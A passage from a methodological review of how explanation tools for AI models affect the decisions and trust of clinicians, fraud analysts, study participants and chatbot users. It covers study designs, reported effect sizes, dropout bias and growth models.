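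These differences make planted defects easier to find, but the working conditions in the studies made them harder to find. Participants had about an hour with an unfamiliar model, while a developer may know her data well and can run further tests. Hit rates in real work could therefore be higher or lower than in the studies. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real situations and proposes a shared collection of faulty models and misleading datasets.

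Researchers could choose more realistic defects from records of actual bugs. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in language-model agents from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face forums. Such records leave out defects that nobody noticed, and developers need explanations most for those defects.

A successful repair would be better evidence than a match with a planted answer. *Insights Generator* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for analyzing agents' traces don't measure how much an analysis improves the agent. Yan and colleagues come closer with a system that turns people's corrections into reusable instructions, which raised a coding agent's success rate on a benchmark from 65% to 68%. The gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the chart helped anyone diagnose a failure. None of these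 studies gave professional developers a defective current language model, compared their work with and without an explanation tool, and checked whether their repairs kept working.

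## Studies with clinicians and other domain experts

A developer who suspects that the tumor program relies on the ruler can crop the ruler out of an image and run the program again. A doctor usually can't do this, but she knows more about tumors. Her knowledge may help her notice that an explanation makes no medical sense, but it may also lead her to dismiss good advice that contradicts her first impression.

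Studies with experts are also harder to run. Experts' time is expensive, so researchers often have few participants or few cases from each. Experts disagree, so there may be no agreed answer to score them against. At work, they are legally responsible for what they decide. A doctor may want an explanation that she can repeat to a patient or a court, even if it doesn't change her diagnosis. In an experiment, her decisions can't harm a patient or get her sued, so she may check advice less carefully than she normally would.

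### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The six from intensive care imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest they hadn't suspected. The four from the emergency department imagined a score that put a healthy-looking patient in a high-risk category.

The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which facts about the patient had produced the result, so that they could compare those facts with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain each result was, and suggested reporting only those with very high certainty because they already dealt with too many alarms. Some liked the idea of being shown similar patients when making a diagnosis, but not under the time pressure of intensive care or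 an emergency department.

These ten people already knew about such tools, and none of them used one in the study. Their answers can help decide what to build and test, but they don't show whether doctors make better decisions when they get what they asked for. Later experiments tested two of the requests.

### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested the request for facts about the patient. They recruited 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug for 17 fictional patients, five without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation. A third of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model so that participants couldn't learn how much to trust any one model.

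Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had an empty one stating only that the advice was based on diagnostic codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history or with prescribing rules, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

To score the choices, five experienced specialists rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and the most common rating became the drug's score.

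| Recommendation | Average score | Confidence (1–5) | Rated usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 3.67 | Not applicable |
| Correct, unexplained | 0.394 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| Correct, with patient facts | 0.397 | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Wrong, unexplained | 0.298 | 3.60 | 3.38 |
| Wrong, with patient facts | 0.262 | 3.67 | 3.48 |

Across all 12 recommendations, the average score was 0.356, practically the same as without advice. Someone who always followed the advice would have scored 0.667. The facts the Toronto clinicians had asked for made no real difference when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw these facts scored significantly lower than they did without advice.

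Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations are not enough to prevent over-reliance. The table supports that conclusion, but it doesn't establish that the facts made wrong advice more harmful, because the difference of 0.036 from wrong advice without an explanation is within the margin of error.

Confidence hardly varied, even though the average score was a third lower in the last row than in row three. A hospital that monitored only its doctors' confidence would therefore have missed the harm.

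The scores also depend on the five specialists. Clinicians working alone scored below "fair" on average, which could mean that they prescribe badly or that they disagree with the panel about good prescribing. A psychiatrist with a sound reason for an unusual choice would lose points.

### A biased model in the hospital

US regulators have asked developers to make the logic of medical AI open to review so that clinicians can check the reasoning behind a result. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such checking works in a 2023 study in *JAMA*. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the University of Michigan, where Jabbour's team works.

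The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they saw two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The study also showed 226 randomly chosen participants heat maps of the X-ray areas the model used.

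Some of the models were deliberately biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted low bone density instead of anything in the lungs. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
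| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the loss of diagnostic accuracy caused by the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that this surprised her, because the team had made the maps obviously wrong. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that the patients didn't have.

To benefit from a heat map, a clinician has to know that it shows what the model relied on, notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, and discount the prediction. The participants were not radiologists, who might have managed this more often. They also answered a web survey, which may have encouraged them to hurry. Even so, the bias took away about five times as many points as the heat maps recovered, so a hospital would probably gain more by testing a model for bias before buying it than by adding heat maps.

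The main outcome was accuracy, and neither account includes ratings of trust or confidence. The clinicians may have trusted the biased models or followed them despite doubts.

### Recent studies of medical images

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a program's diagnosis, but not which features the program detected there. To address this, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a program that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' vocabulary. Fourteen dermatologists labeled features, such as black dots at the edge, in 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The program learned to detect these features, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that are characteristic of the disease. Its explanation names those features and outlines them on the image.

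In one study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with a program's diagnoses, and finally with both its diagnoses and its explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the last two phases with an improved program. Its 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images while a camera tracked their eyes.

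*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The explanations were saliency maps.

| Study | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

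In the two studies with an unaided phase, the advice added five or six points and the explanations added less than one. Only the 2025 gain from explanations was statistically significant. That gain was roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

Part of that gain may come from practice, since the dermatologists had already diagnosed the same images without explanations. A comparison group that diagnosed the images twice without explanations would show how much.

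In the 2024 study, explanations changed clinicians' ratings far more than their accuracy. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the program's diagnoses by 18%, while the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Clinicians also agreed with the program slightly more often (79.5% of images, up from 77.1%). When the program was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this second increase was not significant, so the higher trust did not come with a better ability to catch mistakes.

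The trust ratings partly reflected whether the clinician and the program had reached the same answer, averaging 7.55 when they had and 4.80 when they hadn't. A program could therefore get higher ratings by giving answers that clinicians already agree with.

The explanation phase also showed doctors how certain the program was, which was the other request from Toronto. Their average trust was 6.95 when the program was certain and 6.96 when it was uncertain, so they seem not to have used this information when deciding how far to trust a diagnosis. Their confidence in their own diagnoses differed between the two cases, but only by 0.13 points.

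Eye tracking records what people look at without asking them. In the 2025 study, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the program or when a lesion was complex. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort. Disagreement may make doctors look more carefully, which would be useful if the program is wrong, but the extra stops could equally reflect confusion.

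The wider evidence is weaker than these three studies. The 2026 review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of these, according to the review, is the pneumonia experiment by Mertes and colleagues, but nearly all its participants were laypeople. Another of the eight was only a survey, in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust.

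### Separating explanations from advice

Several studies with experts can't isolate the effect of explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticizes one in which five anesthesiologists predicted which patients would run low on oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with an explained risk score than without AI, but none of them saw the score without the explanation.

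Trials of language models can have the same gap. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had 50 US physicians watch a video of a patient with chest pain, answer questions about risk and treatment, and then reconsider their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes the same kind of trial, with physicians randomly assigned to see either a white male or a Black female patient. This design can show whether advice changes decisions, and whether it does so equally for both patients, but not what the model's reasoning adds to the effect of its answers.

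Whether a study includes wrong advice also matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but the researchers acknowledge that they tested only correct advice. The benefit may therefore come from doctors following the advice more often, as in the used-car study.

As models improve, they will make too few mistakes for a small study to test how doctors respond to those mistakes. Researchers will then have to add mistakes on purpose, as Jabbour and colleagues did, or recruit many more doctors.

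### Negotiating with a recommendation

Treatment is harder to study than diagnosis, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. For example, doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with antibiotics. They also support blood pressure with intravenous fluids, drugs called vasopressors, or both, but they often disagree about which to use and how much.

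In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients from real hospital records. They had no AI advice for the first patient and saw a model's one-sentence recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that most influenced how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, the chart ranked five possible treatments.

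The chart of measurements raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a 7-point scale, compared with the sentence alone. It also raised their ratings of how much the AI increased their confidence, by 1.08 points. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with either version. Without any recommendation, their choices matched the model's 33% of the time.

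The thinking aloud revealed what the agreement rate missed.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation completely or overruled it |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Among the clinicians who negotiated, one agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another was happy to use the AI's exact dose after agreeing with its choice of treatment. The usual measures of reliance classify a decision as either following the advice or not, so the first clinician would count as rejecting it. Researchers who study treatment should record the choice of drug, dose and timing separately.

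Clinicians also had medical reasons to reject the advice. The model worked with fixed dose ranges, and one of its fluid doses was so small that a clinician compared it to "sprinkling water on her." Eleven participants wanted bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan, that the model didn't have and no explanation of it could have supplied.

The explanations may have made the work harder. Clinicians rated the case with the ranked treatments 1.08 points more difficult than the case without AI. One described spending extra mental energy guessing where the recommendations came from.

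Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done, so agreement with the model would probably be higher in ordinary use. Every clinician also saw the four versions in the same order, so the ratings may have risen partly because the tool became familiar.

### Fraud analysts and the cost of mistakes

Fraud detection has clearer answers than sepsis, because a retailer eventually learns which orders were fraudulent. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a study with three professional analysts who review an online retailer's orders when a model can't clearly classify them. The analysts first saw only the order data, then also the model's risk score, and finally also a list of the six features that had affected the score most. The lists came from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which is a method for models built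 from decision trees.

Half of the orders in this experiment were fraudulent, although the true share among reviewed orders was about 15%. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, new orders and the true share. They let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and added fake explanations made of random features. They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, which they call percent dollar regret. With the costs they chose, the formula becomes:

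regret = (0.8 × value of good orders blocked + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all good orders)

The 4 stands for the sale plus future purchases worth three times as much. Blocking a good order costs 0.8 times its value on average, because the customer may give up on the purchase or never return. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value.

Suppose 100 orders are worth $100 each and 15 are fraudulent. An analyst who approves them all is right 85% of the time but has a regret of 13.2%. In every condition of the second experiment, the real analysts were less accurate but had lower regret.

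| Information | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second | Regret, second | Seconds per order, second | Answers "sure", second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 | 12% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 | 24% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 | 33% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 | 36% |

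In the first experiment, the score made analysts much less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate, and explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. The times include ten minutes for each order passed to a senior colleague.

Amarasinghe and colleagues write that explanations produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy in the first experiment, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The clearest reversal between the two experiments is therefore in the results for the score.

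The artificial fraud rate may explain the result. Analysts who expect little fraud approve most orders, which lowers their accuracy far more when half the orders are fraudulent. But the second experiment changed several things at once, and the analysts had more practice by then, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

The ratings are also a poor guide to the outcomes. In the second experiment, analysts were most confident with LIME and most often rated its information as high quality. But regret was highest with LIME, though the differences in regret were not significant. The same three people had liked LIME least in the first experiment. Confidence also rose from stage to stage, so practice may account for some of it.

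Analysts recognized that something was wrong with the fake explanations, which showed random features, and rated the information much lower. Their regret with these explanations was 9.0%, about the same as with the score alone. Ratings could therefore be used to tell real explanations from fake ones, although the real ones were no more useful.

### Does expertise change the effect?

Sivaraman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice regardless of its quality, while novices relied too much on incorrect advice. This suggests that explanations would need to have opposite effects on the two groups. Results are more mixed in studies that compare participants within one experiment.

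In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained slightly more accuracy from explanations. The correlation was 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy lost the most accuracy when explanations were added, but they had also been the most accurate group with the program's diagnoses alone. Groups that score unusually high in one round tend to score lower in the next by chance, so the explanations may not have caused the whole drop.

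Jacobs and colleagues asked clinicians about a different kind of expertise, their familiarity with machine learning. Those with no familiarity chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves "extremely familiar". Clinicians more familiar with machine learning also rated the recommendations as more useful (a correlation of .317) and were more confident in their choices, but their choices scored lower.

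Oddly, the participants praised the advice but almost never took it. Random picks from the 24 rated drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so some participants may not have been paying attention. Jacobs and colleagues recruited them through social media and paid each a $20 gift card. Online studies of experts need to check that participants can do the task, for example by including a few patients for whom every competent prescriber would avoid the same drug.

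A doctor can have years of practice, skill at a particular task or knowledge of AI without having the other two. Researchers who want to know which doctors benefit from explanations should therefore measure skill itself, using a set of unaided cases. They should then measure the effect of explanations on separate cases. Otherwise, a doctor who scored well by luck on the first set could seem to get worse when given explanations.

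### What a handful of experts can show

Many evaluations with experts consist of a short questionnaire. In *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease*, Al-bakri, Wan Bejuri and colleagues (2025) showed five doctors a diagnostic model's outputs, along with heat maps of brain scans and charts of clinical data. They report a "100% trust score", though only one doctor reported full trust. The other four reported conditional trust, meaning they understood the diagnosis but wanted further clarification.

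Combining full and conditional trust hides the most useful result, that four of the five specialists were not yet satisfied. The developers could ask those four what was unclear and fix it. Five people are enough for that, because a confusing chart is worth fixing even if it confuses only some doctors.

Five people are too few to estimate how many specialists would trust the model. Even if they were a random sample, a result of one in five would be compatible with a true share from about 1% to 72%. The questionnaire also can't show whether the explanations improved diagnoses.

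The choice of respondents matters as well as their number. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* (Alabi, Almangush and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a tool that predicts whether tongue cancer will return, which scored 0.74 on the System Causability Scale. Eight of the 11 respondents were cancer or machine-learning researchers, and only three were pathologists, radiologists or surgeons. All 11 came from a group that had recently published on machine learning in this area. A surgeon who has never worked with such models might find the tool much harder to use.

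Giving each expert more cases only partly makes up for having few experts. The three fraud analysts reviewed 500 orders in each condition of the second experiment, so the results are fairly precise for those three people, but a fourth analyst might use explanations quite differently.

If the true effect of explanations is 0.29 standard deviations, as the 2025 melanoma study found, a researcher would need to test about 95 doctors, each with and without explanations, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance falls to roughly 40% with 35 doctors, the number in the study of neurosurgeons, and to below 10% with five. The neurosurgeon study could therefore easily have missed a real benefit.

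## Repeated use and field studies

The dermatologists in the 2025 melanoma study diagnosed 16 images each. A doctor who uses the tumor program at work may see that many in a morning and use the program for years. Her behavior can change over that time in ways a single session can't show.

Saliency maps may at first interest a doctor using a program to classify medical images because they are new, so her ratings could fall as the novelty wears off, and she may stop opening them. If biopsies later show which labels were wrong, she can learn when the program fails, whether or not its explanations are good. She may lose trust in the program after a serious mistake, either briefly or permanently. She may also lose some of her own skill if she lets the program do most of the classifying, and nobody may notice until she has to work without it.

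### Trials, sessions and years

Researchers can give participants many trials in one session, bring them back for several sessions, or observe people who use a deployed system at work. Forty trials in one session can show how trust responds to a mistake, but participants have no time to forget, get bored or talk to colleagues. In Alam and Mueller's study, for example, participants went through a simulated six-week illness in 20 minutes. Repeated sessions over several weeks give participants time for these things to happen, though some won't come back. People observed at work face real consequences and are free to ignore the system, but the researcher usually can't decide who gets explanations.

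In a study lasting several months, a researcher might ask for a short rating every week, such as the three-item trust scale, and save longer questionnaires for the beginning and end. To detect a loss of skill, she also needs the doctors to classify new images without the program, once before they start using it and again every few months. A comparison group that never uses the program should classify the same images, in case the later ones are harder.

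The program can log every label, whether the doctor opened the explanation, and what she decided. Doctors may open an explanation without reading it, but the opening rate still helps to estimate from laboratory results how much explanations improve accuracy in practice. Suppose accuracy rises by ten points in an experiment that makes everyone read the explanation. If doctors in a hospital open it for one image in ten, the gain across all images is about one point.

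Doctors probably open explanations for the hardest images, so their accuracy could be lower on those images even if the explanations help. A researcher therefore can't measure the benefit by comparing accuracy on images where doctors opened the explanation with accuracy on images where they didn't. The researcher could instead make explanations unavailable for a random share of images.

### Separating a starting level from a change

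Weekly ratings combine two things that researchers want to keep apart, namely how much a doctor trusts the program at the start and how her trust changes. A simple growth model gives each person a straight line:

rating = (β₀ + u₀) + (β₁ + u₁) × weeks + error

Here β₀ is the average starting level and β₁ is the average change per week, while u₀ and u₁ are one person's differences from those averages. Suppose β₀ is 4.0 and β₁ is 0.10 on a 7-point scale. A doctor with a u₀ of −1.0 and a u₁ of 0.15 starts at 3.0 and gains 0.25 a week, so the model predicts a rating of 5.0 after eight weeks, compared with 4.8 for the average doctor. A survey given only in week 8 would show that she was slightly more trusting than average, but not that she had started a point below average.

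To test the effect of explanations, the researcher can let the slope β₁ differ between doctors with and without them. Novelty might raise ratings for two weeks before they fall again. A straight line would fit that pattern poorly, so she may need a separate slope for the first weeks, which requires more than two or three ratings from each person.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Dropout can raise a program's average satisfaction rating even as the program gets worse. In a hypothetical study, 40 doctors rate their satisfaction with a program from 1 to 5 each month. The half who like it keep answering, while most of the half who dislike it stop using it and stop answering.

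| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by each satisfied doctor | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Satisfied doctors answering | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rating by each dissatisfied doctor | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Dissatisfied doctors answering | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| **Average of the answers received** | **3.5** | **3.7** | **4.1** |
| Average if all 40 had answered | 3.5 | 3.35 | 3.15 |

Every doctor's satisfaction falls, but the reported average rises by 0.6 points because the most dissatisfied doctors are missing from the later responses. Among the 22 doctors who answered all three times, the average falls from 4.3 to 4.1. This still understates the decline because it excludes those missing doctors.

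A growth model uses every rating a doctor gave before she left, so it would also detect the decline. Its estimates can be biased if doctors leave because of something that happened after their last rating, such as a missed cancer. Researchers should therefore report how many doctors left, compare their last ratings with those of the doctors who stayed, and ask a few of the doctors who left why they stopped.

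### Introducing explanations ward by ward

If a hospital adds explanations everywhere on the same day, nobody can separate their effect from the effects of other changes around that time. With a staggered introduction, wards get the explanations at different times, ideally in random order. The table shows the share of the program's mistakes that doctors catch in three invented wards. Bold figures mark months with explanations. In month 3, a new scanner arrives that makes mistakes easier to spot.

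| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 50% | **56%** | **61%** | **61%** |
| Ward B | 50% | 50% | **61%** | **61%** |
| Ward C | 50% | 50% | 55% | **61%** |

Comparing wards within month 2 or month 3 shows that explanations add six points. A hospital that introduced them everywhere in month 3 would have seen a rise from 50% to 61% and might have credited them with all 11 points. The design can also reveal novelty effects, because Ward A would fall behind Ward C in month 4 if the benefit wore off. With only three wards, one unusual ward could distort the results, so a real study would need many more.

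### Twenty legal cases in a row

Patricia Kahr and colleagues have studied how trust develops over many decisions in one session. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI that was either highly accurate or not. The advice came with either human-like or more abstract explanations. Trust was higher with the accurate model and rose over the session, and reliance did not decline.

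Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) extended this work in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* and got comparable results in a replication. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the model was accurate. Designers should want this pattern, since explanations that also increased reliance on the inaccurate model would have been merely persuasive.

Kahr and colleagues also found that trust on earlier cases correlated with trust on later ones, and that earlier trust was related to later reliance and vice versa. Stable differences between people can account for part of these correlations. An analysis has to remove those differences, as a growth model does, before it can show that experience on one case changes behavior on the next.

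*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, tested how trust recovers after an AI error. In the experiment, 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving AI advice, with an error either early or late. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. People may become more tolerant of an occasional error once a system has performed well for a while. But these participants regained trust within a few cases, in an experiment where they did not have to explain an error to a patient's family, as a clinician might.

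### First impressions

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested whether the order in which people see a system's errors affects their trust, and whether the effect depends on their expertise. They recruited 116 people, some with at least a year of university coursework in entomology and others with little or no knowledge of it. Participants reviewed an image classifier's labels for 40 insects and other arthropods, along with saliency maps that an entomologist had made. The labels were right for 19 images and wrong for 21. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images.

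Experienced participants who saw the errors first had lower average trust than each of the other three groups. Experienced participants who saw the correct labels first changed their trust the most as the errors arrived. Experienced participants therefore seem to have lowered their trust more readily than they raised it. A system that makes errors early can lose the users who are best able to judge it, even if everything afterward is correct.

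The novices' trust stayed relatively high in both orders, and Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices couldn't recognize the errors. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that students needed feedback to learn from an assistant's record. All participants saw saliency maps, so the experiment can't show whether explanations weaken or strengthen first impressions.

The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths early relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. People who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated the system. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites a study in which the order of right and wrong outputs affected mental models and performance more than explanations did.

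*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box marked where a fictitious classifier had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the classifier's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through the session, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%. The order had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the classifier, but no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was. In the second experiment, participants believed that developers had updated the model between two consecutive sessions, and order had no effect on agreement.

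The two sets of results are compatible. Nourani and colleagues put about 20 errors in a row, while the classifier in the face study had an error rate that never exceeded 60%. Most people can also find a face in a photograph and correct the box themselves, so they depend less on their impression of the system. The smaller effect is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because real systems rarely make 20 errors in a row and then no more. Researchers can still easily avoid the problem by giving each participant a different random order.

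### Three sessions in a week

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, had participants complete three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants did two searches on a housing website for the one house out of 12 that met a client's requirements, such as a maximum rent. They could click a button to get a suggestion from an "intelligent system". The suggestions within a session were either all correct or all wrong, which gave eight possible sequences across the three sessions. Participants filled in the Jian scale at the end of each session.

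The website logged whether people opened the suggestion and whether they then submitted it. These are six of the eight groups:

| Suggestions in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | Opened it, first search | Opened it, last search | Submitted it after opening, last search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 54% | 29% | 14% |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 62% | 54% | 21% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 71% | 63% | 73% |
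| Wrong, right, right | 54% | 69% | 72% |
| Right, right, wrong | 68% | 72% | 11% |
| Right, right, right | 77% | 69% | 89% |

People can open a suggestion without following it. After two good sessions, 72% of the fifth group still opened the suggestion on the last search, but only 11% of those who did submitted the wrong house. Participants could check the suggested house against the client's requirements, so the result may not carry over to advice that is harder to verify.

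The groups' opening rates already differed on the first search, before anyone had seen a suggestion, ranging from 54% to 85% across all eight groups. With about 25 people in each group, these differences are probably due to chance, but they carry over into the average rates, which Tolmeijer and colleagues interpret as a sign that first impressions matter. Researchers need to separate starting levels from change in logs as well as in ratings.

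The trust scores have a similar problem. Average trust over the three sessions was higher when only the first session was good than when only the last one was. This could happen even if first impressions had no special weight. Suppose everyone starts at a trust level of 4 and moves halfway toward 6 after a good session and halfway toward 2 after a bad one. The group with a good first session would have scores of 5, 3.5 and 2.75, averaging 3.75. The group with a good last session would have scores of 3, 2.5 and 4.25, averaging 3.25. The first group's average is higher because its good session raises all three scores instead of only the last.

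The evidence for trust repair is stronger. When two good sessions followed a bad one, trust rose from each session to the next. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may forgive early mistakes when a system seems to be learning.

The study also shows how quickly a longitudinal sample shrinks, even over five days and with a bonus for returning. Of the 255 people who started, 203 finished. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded two as unreliable and left 26 others out of the trust analysis because they never opened a suggestion. The reported statistics imply that the main comparison of trust scores used only 154 people, or 60% of those who started. People who never use a system can't meaningfully rate it, but excluding them means the trust scores cover only those willing to try it.

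Performance also does not always change smoothly. Participants found the right house in 78% of searches in the first session, 66% in the second and 92% in the third. Researchers who stopped after two sessions might have concluded that people get worse with practice.

### Radiologists, sepsis alerts and truck schedules

Field studies can show whether people use a system when they don't have to. In a study published in 2022, Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists at a large US hospital who used AI tools to look for breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer consistently took the results into account. They had developed ways of questioning the results and relating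 them to their own reasoning. The radiologists in the other two departments had not, and they did not use the results in their final decisions.

The departments differed in their tools, tasks and staff, so the observations can't prove that questioning the results led people to use them. The observations do suggest that an explanation has to fit into a routine for questioning the results, and that a department without time for such a routine may get little from the explanation.

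Katharine Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 on a sepsis-warning tool that five hospitals had used over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner than when they didn't. The comparison adjusts for how ill the patients were according to their records, but it can't adjust for what clinicians saw at the bedside. A clinician who could see that a patient was deteriorating would probably both confirm the alert and order antibiotics sooner.

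Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to the next one. They may have learned that the alerts were useful, or the people who liked the tool may have been the ones who used it from the start. Researchers would have to follow individual clinicians from their first alert onward to distinguish between these explanations.

For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The experts came to trust the system even though they could point out its flaws. Frequent attempts to improve the system hindered that trust by making it harder to understand and control. The experts also overrode some decisions they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being.

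Interviews like these can reveal reasons that logs don't contain. But people who have used a system for years may not remember how they felt about it in the first month, and the interviews leave out anyone who left the company because of the system.

### Half a million replies to chatbots

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people question chatbots' answers in real conversations. They analyzed 489,283 answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to let researchers collect. A language model classified each user message. In "checking", the user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example with "Are you sure?" In "challenging", the user disputes the answer or proposes a different one.

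Users checked or challenged what they were told in 28.7% of their 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. About 32% of the answers invoked an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address that users could follow. The 32% figure is probably too high, because the detection method was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small audit. The released records may also lack some links that users saw, which would make the 1.3% figure too low.

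Some answers came with a visible reasoning trace, the closest thing to an explanation in these records. Users in the publicly shared conversations were more inclined to challenge such answers than to check them, while users in the other collection were more inclined to check them. The two collections differ in their users, models and recorded features, so it is unclear what effect the traces had.

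Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. Users who had checked or challenged one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so again at the next opportunity than users who had accepted it. Within a single conversation, the difference was between about −3 and +8 points, depending on the method and the conversation's length. Most of the apparent persistence therefore comes from differences between conversations, perhaps in the user or the topic.

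The logs don't record whether a user clicked on a source or looked something up elsewhere. Someone who confirms the answer in another tab and moves on counts as accepting it, just like someone who believed it without checking. Someone who finds that the answer is wrong and leaves doesn't count at all, because Biswas and Lin had to exclude answers without a reply. The logs also don't show which challenges were correct. If checking rises after a company adds explanations, users could have become more careful, or the explanations could be confusing.

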